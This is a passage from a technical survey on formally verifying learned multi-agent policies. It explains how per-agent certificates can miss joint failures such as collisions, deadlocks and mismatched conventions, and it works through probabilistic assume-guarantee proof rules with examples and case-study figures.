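A check could cover small changes in a stochastic policy if the model gave a range for each probability instead of a single value. Storm supports such models, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026). But ranges wide enough to cover further training might give bounds too loose to be useful.

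### Checking a plan before training

An earlier approach avoids the full model by verifying a coarse plan first and training the agents to follow it. El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)*, tested it on a game in which three agents collect flags in a building watched by cameras. The game has about 820 million states, compared with about 15,000 when there is only one agent.

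The method merges states where the facts relevant to the requirements are the same, such as which flags the agents have collected, and replaces single moves with longer manoeuvres. Storm checked 1,000 joint plans generated for this smaller model. Only one met all the requirements, which included a probability of at least 0.8 that all three agents reach the goal.

The agents then trained under a shield, a program that blocks any action that departs from the plan. After training, the researchers switched the shield off and measured the agents' behaviour over 10,000 runs per evaluation. All three reached the goal with an estimated probability of 0.838, close to the 0.839 that Storm had computed for the plan. The second agent was caught with probability 0.118, well below the 0.297 computed for the riskiest way of passing each camera.

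These results suggest that the agents had learned to follow the plan, but the proof covers only the plan, not the networks. Once the shield is off, a network could depart from the plan in situations that were rare in training. COOL-MC checks the networks themselves, but only when the chain is small enough to build.

### Work since 2025

Most recent studies in this line check a single policy. Besides the work on bridges, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) covers sepsis treatment, and *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) covers policies that run on quantum hardware.

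The method also works when the policy is a language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, describe each state in a prompt, read an action from the model's answer and expand the chain as before. They fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same answer, and the result holds for that seed. The model must also have no memory of earlier steps.

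Running the language models took most of the time in these experiments. In Frozen Lake, a grid game with slippery ice, a small DeepSeek model that reasons before it answers took more than four hours for a chain of 17 states, or about 15 minutes per state. A small Llama model took 13 seconds for the same number of states. At the DeepSeek model's speed, the 6,720 states of the Pokémon endgame would take about 70 days, although a tool could query many states in parallel. On a simple stock-trading task, the DeepSeek model hit the five-hour time limit.

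For teams that act simultaneously, some of the same researchers have turned to testing. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for starting positions where the agents' estimates of their shared future reward disagree. They test the team only from those positions, because each test takes a lot of computation.

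The method's success varied from game to game. By design, it flags about 10% of starting positions. In a game where two separately trained agents have to spread out over landmarks, the flagged positions accounted for 22.3% of the failures. In a game with knights, wizards and zombies, they accounted for only 6%, which is worse than picking positions at random.

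## What goes wrong only when the agents are checked together?

Certifying each agent separately takes less computation than checking the whole team, but the team can still be unsafe even when every certificate is correct. An agent may be safe with one partner and dangerous with another, and some requirements concern a relation between agents that no requirement on a single agent can express.

### Two correct certificates and an unsafe pair

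The randomising robot at the crossing enters a free crossing with probability 1/2 in each round. Suppose an engineer checks it beside a deferring robot, which stays put until the other robot is done. The randomising robot always has the crossing to itself, so the probability of a collision is 0. A second engineer checks the deferring robot, with a randomising robot as its partner, and finds that it gets across with probability 1. Both results are right, but neither carries over to a pair of identical robots:

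| Pair | Probability of a collision | Probability that both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising and deferring | 0 | 1 |
| Two randomising | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Two deferring | 0 | 0 |

The two randomising robots are the pair from the original example. Two deferring robots never collide, but each waits for the other to finish, so neither ever enters.

The mistake is that each check fixed a partner that the real system does not contain. M(π₁, π₂) denotes the Markov chain that policies π₁ and π₂ produce together. The engineers analysed M(π₁, σ₂) and M(σ₁, π₂), where σ₁ and σ₂ are stand-ins for the missing robot. The deployed system is M(π₁, π₂), which nobody has built or checked. Testing a robot on an empty floor also uses a stand-in, a partner that is always absent.

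A stricter approval process for single robots would not solve the problem. Suppose a regulator keeps a list of approved robots and lets any two of them share a crossing. A randomising robot works well with a deferring one, so both belong on the list, but the list then also permits two randomising robots. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove in general that, for software agents that exchange messages, no list of individually approved agents can permit every safe pair and no unsafe ones.

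### A requirement that belongs to the pair

In the coin-collection game from Gross's turn-based experiments, the agents were checked with their real partners, but checking only whether each agent survives would miss the risk of collision. An agent can attack another in a neighbouring cell, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.4. The three agents' probabilities of ever being knocked out were 0, 0.001 and 0, while the probability of a collision was 0.36.

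All four figures come from chains that contain all three trained policies, but whether agent 1 is knocked out depends only on agent 1's hit points. A collision depends on the positions of two agents at the same moment, so the properties of individual agents do not express it.

Knowing where each agent is likely to be would not be enough either. Suppose two robots are each equally likely to be in the left or right cell. They share a cell with probability 1/2 if they choose independently, 0 if they always choose opposite cells, and 1 if they always choose the same cell.

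The knock-out figures may look good partly because a collision ends the game, so nobody can be knocked out afterwards. The rewards also gave the agents little reason to keep apart, since they earned 100 points for a coin and 1 point for any other round, with no explicit penalty for colliding. Gross was not trying to train near-optimal agents, so 0.36 is weak evidence of how often trained teams collide in general.

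### Collisions, standoffs and contested resources

Agents can collide because they all make the same good choice. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained some drone policies in simulation to fly a course as fast as possible without observing any other drone. When four drones using copies of such a policy raced each other, they took the same racing line and collided at the first gate with probability 85%.

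Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 simulated races that mixed policies from all the training methods. The drones trained alone had the fastest laps, at 4.93 seconds on average, but failed to finish most of their races. With almost every training method, drones crashed into each other far more often than into gates or walls, so checking each drone alone on the course would have missed the most common kind of crash.

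It can also be hard to attribute a collision to one agent's policy. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) lists 15 collisions between a trained driving policy and other vehicles in simulated traffic. In two of them, the policy failed to yield at a four-way stop, which a check of its own decisions might have caught. But in three others, a different vehicle hit the policy's vehicle from behind, and in one, the other vehicle drove into oncoming traffic.

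In a deadlock, agents block each other so none can make progress, while in a livelock they keep moving but get nowhere. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) reports that deadlocks in multi-robot navigation commonly arise from symmetry or conflicting paths. Two robots that defer to each other, for example, get stuck because both follow the same rule and see the same situation. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) describes a livelock in neural networks that steer many agents through a crowded space. Agents often moved back and forth between two positions because a deterministic policy repeats its choice whenever the same situation returns. The remedy was a program that checks the last few steps for repeated positions and overrides the network when it finds one.

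Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) used the dining philosophers problem to measure deadlock between language models in *DPBench*. Five copies of a model sit around a table with five forks, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. At every step, an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, put its forks down or wait. An episode counts as a deadlock if every fork is taken but no agent has two, or if any agent has not eaten enough after 30 steps. Newer versions have since replaced the five models tested.

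When the agents acted one at a time, three of the models never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of 20 episodes. About 36% of its actions were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of its failed episodes ran out of time in a standoff, much like the one between the two deferring robots.

Taking the left fork first is reasonable for one agent, but if all five agents do it at once, no forks remain and nobody can eat. When the five agents acted simultaneously, deadlock rates ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for agents that moved at random. With 20 to 30 episodes per setting, GPT-5.2's rate is statistically indistinguishable from that of random play, but Gemini's is clearly higher.

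The same Gemini model did much better under different rules:

| Change to the set-up | Deadlocks |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| Agents in even seats start with the right fork, the others with the left | 0% |
| Ten agents and ten forks | 10% |

Each zero comes from 20 episodes, so true rates of up to about 16% remain plausible. Even so, no one could have predicted these results from a certificate for the model alone, because every row used the same model. The last row shows that adding agents does not always make a joint failure more likely, even though it always adds joint states.

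### Private codes and unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can invent signals that outsiders misread. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, studied this in a two-player cooking game. In one kitchen, only one agent can see which recipe to make, and the other has to cook it. The first agent can press a button that reveals the recipe, but it loses points for the pair. Pairs that trained together learned to avoid this penalty by using their own code, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter.

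In one experiment, ten pairs of agents trained separately and then swapped partners, with 500 episodes for each pairing. Agents scored 154 on average with their own partners and −55 with partners from other pairs. The mismatched agents stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish. Each may have followed its own pair's code perfectly, so examining either network alone would not reveal an error.

Agents can do badly with unfamiliar partners even when there is no code to misread. In the original Overcooked game, where both agents see everything, agents on the Counter Circuit layout scored 163 with their own partners but 59 with others. Gessler and colleagues then repeated the training with episodes that started from situations collected in games between mismatched partners. The scores rose to 184 and 140, which cut the gap from 104 points to 44. Much of the original gap therefore came from situations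 the agents had not met in training, for example because a new partner moved at a different time.

Tools such as COOL-MC build only the states that the checked policies reach. A new partner can lead an agent into states that were left out, and the earlier result does not cover what the agent does there.

Agents from the same training run can still fail in combinations they didn't train in. Geles and colleagues trained four drones together, and these avoided each other almost perfectly by taking complementary racing lines. When each policy raced copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. Training against a varied pool of opponents raised average completion to about 90% with four drones, but it fell to 56% with eight drones, which was more than the policy had encountered in training.

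Cooperation with new partners does not always break down. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested Other-Play, a training method that discourages arbitrary choices between equivalent options. They trained agents for the cooperative game Yokai with 11 versions of the software. Separately trained agents scored 4.89 on average when they came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different ones. These results exclude another 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own partners.

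In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write policies as program code that would work well with independently written partners. In the kitchen with the button, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 134 both with their own partners and with partners from separate runs. In another kitchen, where agents trained together in the ordinary way scored 145 with familiar partners and −81 with new ones, its programs scored 174 and 172. Some combinations still did badly. In one layout, for example, Claude Opus 5's programs fell from 209 with their own partners to 120 with partners from separate runs. The programs' scores are averages over partners written by the same model, so they do not bound the damage that a differently designed partner could do.

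### When checking agent by agent is enough

Researchers disagree about how far agent-by-agent checks can go. For cooperative teams, Marzari and colleagues define a team violation as at least one agent's own policy producing a forbidden output in a memory state that the agent could really reach. With this definition, tools can check all agents in parallel "without added conservatism", meaning that splitting the check does not make it reject more teams.

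*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden goal that neither can reach alone, if the goal requires a combination of their capabilities. It concludes that validating components one by one gives no formal guarantee for the whole system.

These positions are compatible because they concern different requirements. If a team fails only when one member breaks a local rule, checking each member separately is enough by definition. The counterexample shows that separate checks are not enough for at least one requirement, but they may still be enough for others.

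Marzari and colleagues leave open when separate checks suffice, but two conditions are enough when they hold together:

- The team requirement splits into local ones, so that it must hold whenever every agent meets its own local requirement.
- Each agent's check covers everything that the other agents can do in the deployed system.

Each agent's check covers how the others behave in the deployed team, so every local requirement holds, and therefore the team requirement holds too. If agent i breaks its local requirement with probability at most εᵢ, the team fails with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ, even if the failures are not independent.

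In the coin-collection game, "nobody is knocked out" splits into one requirement per agent, and Gross computed each agent's probability of being knocked out with its real partners present. The probability that anyone is knocked out is therefore at most about the sum of these, 0 + 0.001 + 0 = 0.001. "Nobody collides" does not follow from these requirements, so the three probabilities give no useful bound on collisions.

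At the crossing, either condition can fail without the other:

| Local requirement | What the check covers | Do the local requirements imply the team's? | Does the check cover the real partner? | Result for two identical robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never collides | A deferring partner | Yes | No | Two randomising robots pass but may collide |
| The robot gets across | A randomising partner | Yes | No | Two deferring robots pass but wait forever |
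| The robot never enters an occupied crossing | Every situation | No | Yes | Two randomising robots pass but may collide |
| The robot enters only after the other is done | Every situation | Yes, for collisions | Yes | No two robots that pass can collide |

The rule in the last row prevents collisions because a collision requires both robots to be on the crossing at once, so at least one must have entered before the other was done. A solver can check this rule on each network separately. But the rule is stricter than necessary, because it rejects the randomising robot, which is safe beside a deferring one. Splitting the check avoids rejecting safe teams in this way only if breaking the local rule already counts as a team failure. The rule also doesn't guarantee progress, since two deferring robots satisfy it while waiting forever.

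Assigning different roles can solve both problems. Suppose robot 1 must enter as soon as the crossing is free, and robot 2 must wait until robot 1 is done and then enter. Each rule concerns one robot, so the rules can be checked separately, and together they guarantee that both robots cross without colliding.

The rule about odd and even seats prevents deadlock at the table in a similar way. If each of the five agents holds one of the five forks, either all hold their left fork or all hold their right. This cannot happen if some agents always pick up their left fork first and others their right. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiment, however, the rule was only an instruction in the prompt. The agents never deadlocked in 20 episodes, which is evidence that they followed the rule, but guaranteeing that they never will would require a proof that they always follow it.

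Requiring an agent to work whatever the others do is often too demanding. The deferring robot gets across only if its partner eventually finishes, so it would fail any check that includes a partner that never moves. A car cannot guarantee that nobody will drive into it from behind. A useful check therefore has to assume something about the other agents, and assume-guarantee rules specify when such assumptions can safely be used to justify one another.

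Another option is to split the requirement into one check for each pair of agents. A collision always involves two agents, so a check that contains both of their real policies can detect it. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) proves, for its class of robot models, that if every pair passes such a check, no two robots in the team will collide, provided that none start in a collision. For n robots this takes n(n − 1)/2 checks, or 190 for a team of twenty.

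## Can each agent be verified separately under assumptions about the others?

A tool can verify each agent separately, provided that the assumptions about the others are also proved and no proof depends on itself. A proof rule then combines the results into a guarantee for the whole team without requiring a joint model. The guarantee can be thousands of times more pessimistic than the truth, because a short assumption leaves out most of what the other agents do.

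In 2010, Kwiatkowska and colleagues published the first fully automated method of this kind for systems that mix chance with open choices, in the paper that supplied the consensus figures above. In 2013, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues extended it to more kinds of property in *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking*. Their case studies are hand-written network protocols, but an agent with a fixed policy fits the same framework because only its partners' choices remain open.

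### Components, actions and guarantees

The method models each component as a probabilistic automaton, which is an MDP in which a state may have several transitions with the same action label. Components share actions the way PRISM's modules do.

Unlike the modules, components can't read each other's variables, so the model has to represent anything one robot observes of another as a shared action, such as "robot 1 enters". A scheduler makes all the open choices, and it may use the whole history and may randomise.

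The simplest assumptions and guarantees are safety properties, which require that some bad sequence of actions never happens. A small automaton, like the earlier one for a warning before a shutdown, reads the actions and moves to an error state as soon as a bad sequence occurs. Deadlines are also safety properties if each clock tick is an action, since "done within ten rounds" fails once ten ticks pass without the robot finishing. "The robot eventually finishes" is not a safety property, because no finite sequence of actions rules out finishing later.

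An assume-guarantee triple connects two such properties:

⟨A⟩≥p M ⟨G⟩≥q

A probabilistic assume-guarantee triple for component M means that G holds with probability at least q under every scheduler for which A holds with probability at least p. The probability of G covers all runs, including those in which A fails, so it is not conditional on A.

The basic proof rule is called asymmetric, because only one of the two components relies on an assumption:

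1. M₁ satisfies A with probability at least p, whatever the rest of the system does.
2. The triple ⟨A⟩≥p M₂ ⟨G⟩≥q holds.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together satisfy G with probability at least q.

A may mention only actions of M₁, and G may mention only actions of M₂ or actions that appear in A.

### A controller that forgets to warn

Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the rule with a controller that shuts down a device. When the controller detects a fault, it should send a warning and then a shutdown signal, but with probability 0.2 it leaves out the warning. A device that gets the warning always powers down properly. Without the warning, it fails to power down properly with probability 0.1. The device must power down properly with probability at least 0.98.

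This system is small enough to check as a whole. The device fails only if the warning is missing and the unwarned shutdown then goes wrong, so the probability of failure is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

To check the system in parts, let A be "the warning comes before the shutdown", which the controller satisfies with probability 0.8. The device's model doesn't include the controller, so a scheduler decides whether a warning arrives. If the scheduler never sends one, the device fails with probability 0.1, so without any assumption the device is guaranteed to avoid failure only with probability 0.9. Assuming that A holds with probability at least 0.8 limits the scheduler to leaving out the warning with probability at most 0.2. The device then fails with probability at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which gives the guarantee of 0.98.

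The device check used only one fact about the controller, its 0.8 probability of giving a warning. Any controller that warns at least as reliably can replace it, and only the new controller needs checking. This could help with trained agents, because further training would otherwise invalidate the result for the whole team.

More generally, if the controller gives the warning with probability at least p, the device guarantees 0.9 + 0.1p. An engineer who needs only 0.97 can therefore accept any controller that gives the warning with probability at least 0.7.

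### Two objectives and a linear program

Ordinary model checking finds the scheduler that makes a single property least likely. The device check involves two properties at once. The triple holds if no scheduler can keep the probability of A at 0.8 or more and still make the device fail with probability above 0.02.

The search must include randomised schedulers. A deterministic scheduler for the device either always warns, so the device never fails, or never warns, which breaks the assumption. A tool that tried only deterministic schedulers would wrongly report that the device never fails. The worst permitted scheduler warns with probability 0.8.

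A linear program can search all randomised schedulers at once. Its variables represent how often, on average, the scheduler takes each transition. Its constraints require that every state is left no more often than it is entered, and the assumption adds one more constraint. For the device, let x be the probability that the scheduler sends a warning first and y the probability that it sends the shutdown without one. The program is then

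maximise 0.1y, subject to x + y ≤ 1, y ≤ 0.2 and x, y ≥ 0.

The maximum is 0.02, at y = 0.2. In general, the time needed is polynomial in the size of M₂ combined with the small automata for A and G. The states of M₁ do not appear in the program.

### Why the separate results combine

The proof takes an arbitrary scheduler σ for the joint system and works out what it looks like from inside each component. A component sees only its own part of the history. Its projected scheduler therefore averages over all joint runs that look the same to it:

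probability of taking a after history h = Pr(the component sees h and then takes a) / Pr(the component sees h)

Any property about a component's own actions has the same probability under the projected scheduler as it has in the joint system under σ. With this fact, the proof takes four steps:

1. M₁ satisfies A under every scheduler, so it does so under the projection of σ.
2. A therefore has probability at least p in the joint system, and also under the projection of σ onto M₂.
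3. The triple for M₂ now applies, so G has probability at least q under that projection.
4. G therefore has probability at least q in the joint system under σ.

(If A mentions actions that M₂ lacks, the method first adds them to M₂ as steps that leave its state unchanged.)

The averaging also explains why component checks have to allow schedulers that randomise or stop. A projected scheduler may randomise even when σ doesn't, because σ's choice can depend on information that isn't available in M₂. It may also stop if σ runs one component forever and never returns to the other. Stopping can't cause a safety violation, but it can keep an agent from finishing. For properties such as "eventually finishes", the 2013 version therefore considers only fair schedulers, under which every component keeps moving with probability 1.

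*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) gives a counterexample to the 2013 theorem as written. The counterexample relies on the theorem's definition of safety, which accepted only infinite sequences of the relevant actions. A component that forever did something unrelated therefore counted as unsafe, although nothing bad had happened. The paper repairs the theorem by accepting finite sequences as well.

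### Agents that rely on each other

The asymmetric rule requires M₁ to satisfy its property whatever the others do, and many agents can't. The randomising robot at the crossing, for example, never gets across if its partner parks there. The circular rule lets M₁ rely on M₂ as well:

1. M₂ satisfies A₂ with probability at least p₂, whatever M₁ does.
2. If M₂ satisfies A₂ with this probability, M₁ ensures A₁ with probability at least p₁.
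3. If M₁ satisfies A₁ with this probability, M₂ ensures G with probability at least q.
4. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together satisfy G with probability at least q.

Suppose a randomising robot meets a deferring one, which enters as soon as the other is done. The argument then runs as follows:

- Whatever its partner does, the deferring robot never enters before the partner is done.
- If the deferring robot stays off the crossing until then, the randomising robot is done within ten rounds with probability 511/512, or about 0.998. It misses the deadline only if it holds back nine times in a row.
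- If the randomising robot is done within ten rounds with this probability, the deferring robot is done within twelve with at least the same probability, since it needs one round to enter and one to leave.

The rule also rejects the two bad pairs from the previous section. Two randomising robots fail because neither can guarantee that it will stay off the crossing until the other is done, and two deferring robots fail because neither can guarantee that it will be done within ten rounds.

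The circular rule amounts to using the asymmetric rule twice, starting from a property that M₂ has unconditionally, so its reasoning is not circular despite its name. Without that starting point, the rule could prove false conclusions. For example, let A₁, A₂ and G all be "the robots never collide". Each triple then means that if the robots never collide, they never collide, which is true of any robots. Two such triples would "prove" that a pair of randomising robots is safe, even though it collides one time in three.

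Mutual reliance can be sound if the promises are ordered in time. Suppose each robot obeys its rule in the first round, and obeys it in every later round if the other robot has obeyed its own rule in all earlier rounds. Then there can be no first violation, so neither robot ever breaks its rule. The triples can't express this argument, because they compare probabilities over whole runs.

The asymmetric rule also extends to a chain of n components. M₁ guarantees A₁, M₂ guarantees A₂ assuming A₁, and so on until the last component guarantees G. Twenty agents then need twenty checks, each with one agent and two small automata. A chain suits a convoy, where each vehicle reacts mainly to the one in front. It suits a crowded crossing less well, because each robot reacts to all the others and would need assumptions about all of them.

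### Components that share no actions

If two components share no actions, their failures can be independent, and a separate rule uses this. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of n fair coins, each showing heads with probability 1/2. Without assuming independence, we can conclude only that at least one coin shows heads with probability at least 1/2, since the coins might always land the same way up. If the coins are independent, the probability is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or about 0.999 for ten coins.

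The asynchronous rule applies this to guarantees. If M₁ ensures G₁ with probability at least p₁ and M₂ ensures G₂ with probability at least p₂, then together they ensure "G₁ or G₂" with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂.

If two parts fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their failure probabilities. Two independent brakes that each fail with probability at most 0.01 both fail with probability at most 0.0001. Independence helps much less when both parts have to work. Adding the two failure probabilities then gives a bound of 0.02 on the probability that at least one fails, and independence lowers this bound only to 0.0199.

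The published rule also lets each component rely on its own assumption, which can make the rule's conclusion false. Suppose the scheduler chooses whether each component does something good or something bad. Let the assumption and the guarantee for each component both be "nothing bad happens, with probability at least 0.5". Both triples hold trivially, and the rule concludes that at least one component stays good with probability at least 0.75. But the scheduler can toss a single coin and use the result for both components. Each component then meets its assumption, but both go bad with probability 0.5, so the conclusion is false.

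The published proof assumes that the two failures are independent, although a scheduler that sees both components can make them dependent. The version by Mertens and colleagues has the same problem. Without assumptions, the rule is sound, because even after M₁ has failed, no scheduler can make M₂ fail with probability above 1 − p₂.

Trained agents can have linked failures without communicating. For example, two copies of a network may be misled by the same signal in the same way. The signal is then an event they share, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

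### What the method saved

The consensus protocol is the method's best result. Kwiatkowska and colleagues wanted a bound on the probability that the processes have not decided by round R. They first calculated, separately for each earlier round and without assumptions, how likely the shared coin procedure is to give all the processes the same value, and combined the results with the asynchronous rule. They then used the combined result as the assumption in a check of the processes. For three processes, the 2010 experiments gave these figures:

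| R | K | Time, checked whole | Time, checked in parts | Variables in the linear program | Probability of no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.3 hours | 30 s | 40,542 | 0.229 |
| 3 | 20 | over 24 hours | 125 s | 40,542 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 2 | 21.9 hours | 376 s | 141,168 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 20 | out of memory | 471.9 s | 141,168 | 0.0006 |

The model in the last row has 2.03 billion states. In both cases where the full check finished, the separate checks gave exactly the same probability. In 2013, Kwiatkowska and colleagues repeated the experiments on a faster machine with four times as much memory. Checking the largest model in parts took 243.4 seconds, while checking it whole still ran out of memory.

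The size of the linear program doesn't depend on K, because K affects only the coin procedure and the assumption replaces that whole procedure with a probability. The number of processes still matters, because the three processes stayed together as one component. With R = 4, going from two processes to three made the linear program 60 times as large. That is far less than the 12,173-fold growth of the full model at K = 20, but a few more processes could still make the check infeasible. Much of the saving came from separating the agents from part of their environment, and the agents were never separated from each other.

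### Bounds that are valid but loose

In the second case study, the answers were much less precise. A new device joining a Zeroconf network picks an address and sends K messages to ask whether it is already in use. An error occurs if the device ends up with an address that is taken. The 2010 experiments used the circular rule, starting from a property that the new device has with certainty, without any assumptions.

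| K | True error probability | Bound from separate checks | Time, checked whole | Time, checked in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 39 s | 9 s |
| 4 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 104 s | 22 s |
| 6 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 275 s | 55 s |
| 8 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 592 s | 108 s |

At K = 6 the bound is nearly 10,000 times the true value. It is still correct, and would be good enough for a requirement of one error in a thousand. But it would mislead an engineer using it to choose K, because it barely changes between two messages and six, although errors actually become nearly 800 times rarer.

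Checking in parts was also slower than the full check for every version of Zeroconf with a deadline. With K = 4 and a deadline of 14 time units, checking in parts took 431 seconds and the full check took 128. Solving a linear program takes more computation than PRISM's usual methods and limits the size of the components the method can handle. The 2013 paper mentions a newer technique based on value iteration that tends to be faster in practice, although it is slower in the worst case.

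A variation on the controller shows how a bound can become so loose. Suppose 10% of shutdowns are emergencies, independently of whether the controller warns, and the device fails only in an emergency without a warning. The true probability of failure is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The bound depends on what the device check assumes:

| Assumption about the controller | Bound on failure |
|---|---|
| It warns with probability at least 0.8 | 0.2 |
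| The same, and emergencies have probability at most 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unwarned emergencies have probability at most 0.02 | 0.02 |

Under the first row's assumption, the scheduler can make every unwarned shutdown an emergency. The second row limits the number of emergencies, but the scheduler can still omit the warning in all of them. Only the last assumption includes the fact that missing warnings and emergencies are unrelated. Writing it requires already knowing which combination of events is dangerous.

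An engineer can estimate how loose a bound is. Solving the linear program also produces the scheduler that causes the worst case for M₂. The engineer fixes M₂'s behaviour to follow this scheduler, which usually makes M₂ much smaller, and checks the result together with the real M₁. This gives a failure probability that the joint system can reach, so the true worst case lies between that probability and the bound. If the two are close, there is no reason to look for a better assumption.

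A suitable assumption may not always exist. Kwiatkowska and colleagues leave open whether every true guarantee has a proof of this kind. Mertens and colleagues discuss a 2012 rule by Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke in which the assumption is a probabilistic automaton. Under that rule, a suitable assumption always exists because M₁ can serve as its own assumption, but using M₁ this way brings back the full joint model. The researchers in both case studies wrote the assumptions by hand from their knowledge of the protocols, which is harder for a neural network.

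### When the probabilities are estimates

The rules so far treat every probability as exact, but the probability that a wheel slips or a sensor misreads is usually estimated from data. Suppose the controller failed to send a warning in 40 of 200 trials, and the device failed to shut down correctly in 20 of 200 trials without a warning. The 95% confidence intervals then reach up to about 0.26 for a missing warning and 0.15 for a failed shutdown without one. At these upper limits the device fails with probability 0.039, so the data support a guarantee of only about 0.96 instead of 0.98.

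Even this guarantee holds with less than 95% confidence, because both intervals have to be right and the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. Larger models need much more data for each estimate. For 1,000 intervals all to be right with 95% confidence, a confidence level of 99.995% for each is enough.

Mertens and colleagues extend the assume-guarantee rules to models with uncertain probabilities. Their 2025 conference paper covers parametric models, in which probabilities are formulas containing unknown parameters whose values stay fixed throughout. If the check of M₁ succeeds for one range of values and the check of M₂ for another, the guarantee holds for every value that lies in both ranges. The asymmetric and circular rules carry over in this form.

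The proven range can be narrower than the true one. In one of their examples, the rule proves the requirement for parameter values up to 0.1, although the joint system meets it up to 1/9. Under another of their rules, if raising a parameter can only make failure more likely in each component, whatever the scheduler does, the same is true of the whole system. An engineer then needs to check only the upper end of the confidence interval.

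The 2026 version adds robust models, in which each transition has a set of possible distributions, such as an interval for each probability. An imaginary player called nature picks a distribution from the set every time the transition occurs. This suits probabilities that drift, for example as a battery runs down. The rules for safety properties still hold if nature's choices may depend on the history and each set contains every mixture of its members.

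The rules can fail if nature has to pick one distribution for each state and keep to it. Suppose a component tosses a coin twice, the probability of heads is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and the bad event is heads followed by tails. When the component is checked separately, heads has the same probability q on both tosses, so the bad event has probability q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. In the joint system, however, the partner's state may change between the tosses. The tosses then start from different joint states, so nature can choose 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. This raises the probability of the bad event to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the bound of 0.25 from the separate check does not hold.

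Gaps in the sets cause a similar problem. Suppose the probability of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9. If the partner first tosses a fair coin in private, nature can choose 0.9 after one result and 0.1 after the other. From the component's point of view, heads then has probability 0.5, which its own check did not cover.

The rules also fail for a common simplification of the joint model that gives each joint outcome its own probability interval. In one example, a component reaches a certain state with probability at most 0.9, but the simplified joint model allows 0.95. The real pair still meets the 0.9 bound, because the simplification adds behaviour that the pair can't produce. But an engineer who checked the bound on the simplified model would find a false violation.

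The choice between the two kinds of model therefore depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If a probability is fixed but known only from a limited number of trials, a parametric model describes it correctly, and the two tosses give a bound of 0.25. A robust model in which the probability can depend on the history is also safe, but it gives 0.81 because it allows the coin's bias to change between tosses. However, checking a parametric model, even one with a single component, is in a much harder complexity class than the same check with known probabilities.

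Mertens and colleagues have not yet implemented any of these extensions. An implementation would need efficient ways to check two objectives at once when the probabilities are uncertain. All the running times above come from models with exact probabilities.

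## Where do assumptions about a learned agent come from, and what enforces them?

A trained network comes with no written specification, so either a tool must infer assumptions about it from a model of the agent, or a designer must write them. The designer can then train the agent to satisfy these assumptions or add a shield that blocks any action that would violate them. A shield gives the strongest guarantee because it works whatever the network has learned, but it can also block safe, useful actions.

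### Inferring an assumption by trial and repair

In the previous section's case studies, researchers wrote the assumptions by hand. In *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*, Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2010) automated this step for the asymmetric rule. Their method uses L*, an algorithm that reconstructs an unknown finite automaton from the answers to a series of queries. Here the automaton describes which sequences of actions the assumption allows, and a model checker answers the queries. If M₂ has to meet the requirement and the tool needs an assumption about M₁, the procedure is:

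1. L* submits single sequences of actions. For each one, the model checker determines whether M₂ still meets the requirement when M₁ behaves in exactly this way.
2. L* builds a candidate assumption A from the answers.
3. The model checker computes the lowest probability p with which A must hold for M₂ to meet the requirement. If even certainty is not enough, A allows something harmful, and L* has to revise it.
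4. The model checker tests whether M₁ satisfies A with probability at least p. If it does, the proof is complete.
5. If it doesn't, the tool combines the runs of M₁ that break A with M₂. If these runs violate the requirement, the system really is unsafe. Otherwise A was probably too strict, and L* uses the runs to propose a better candidate.

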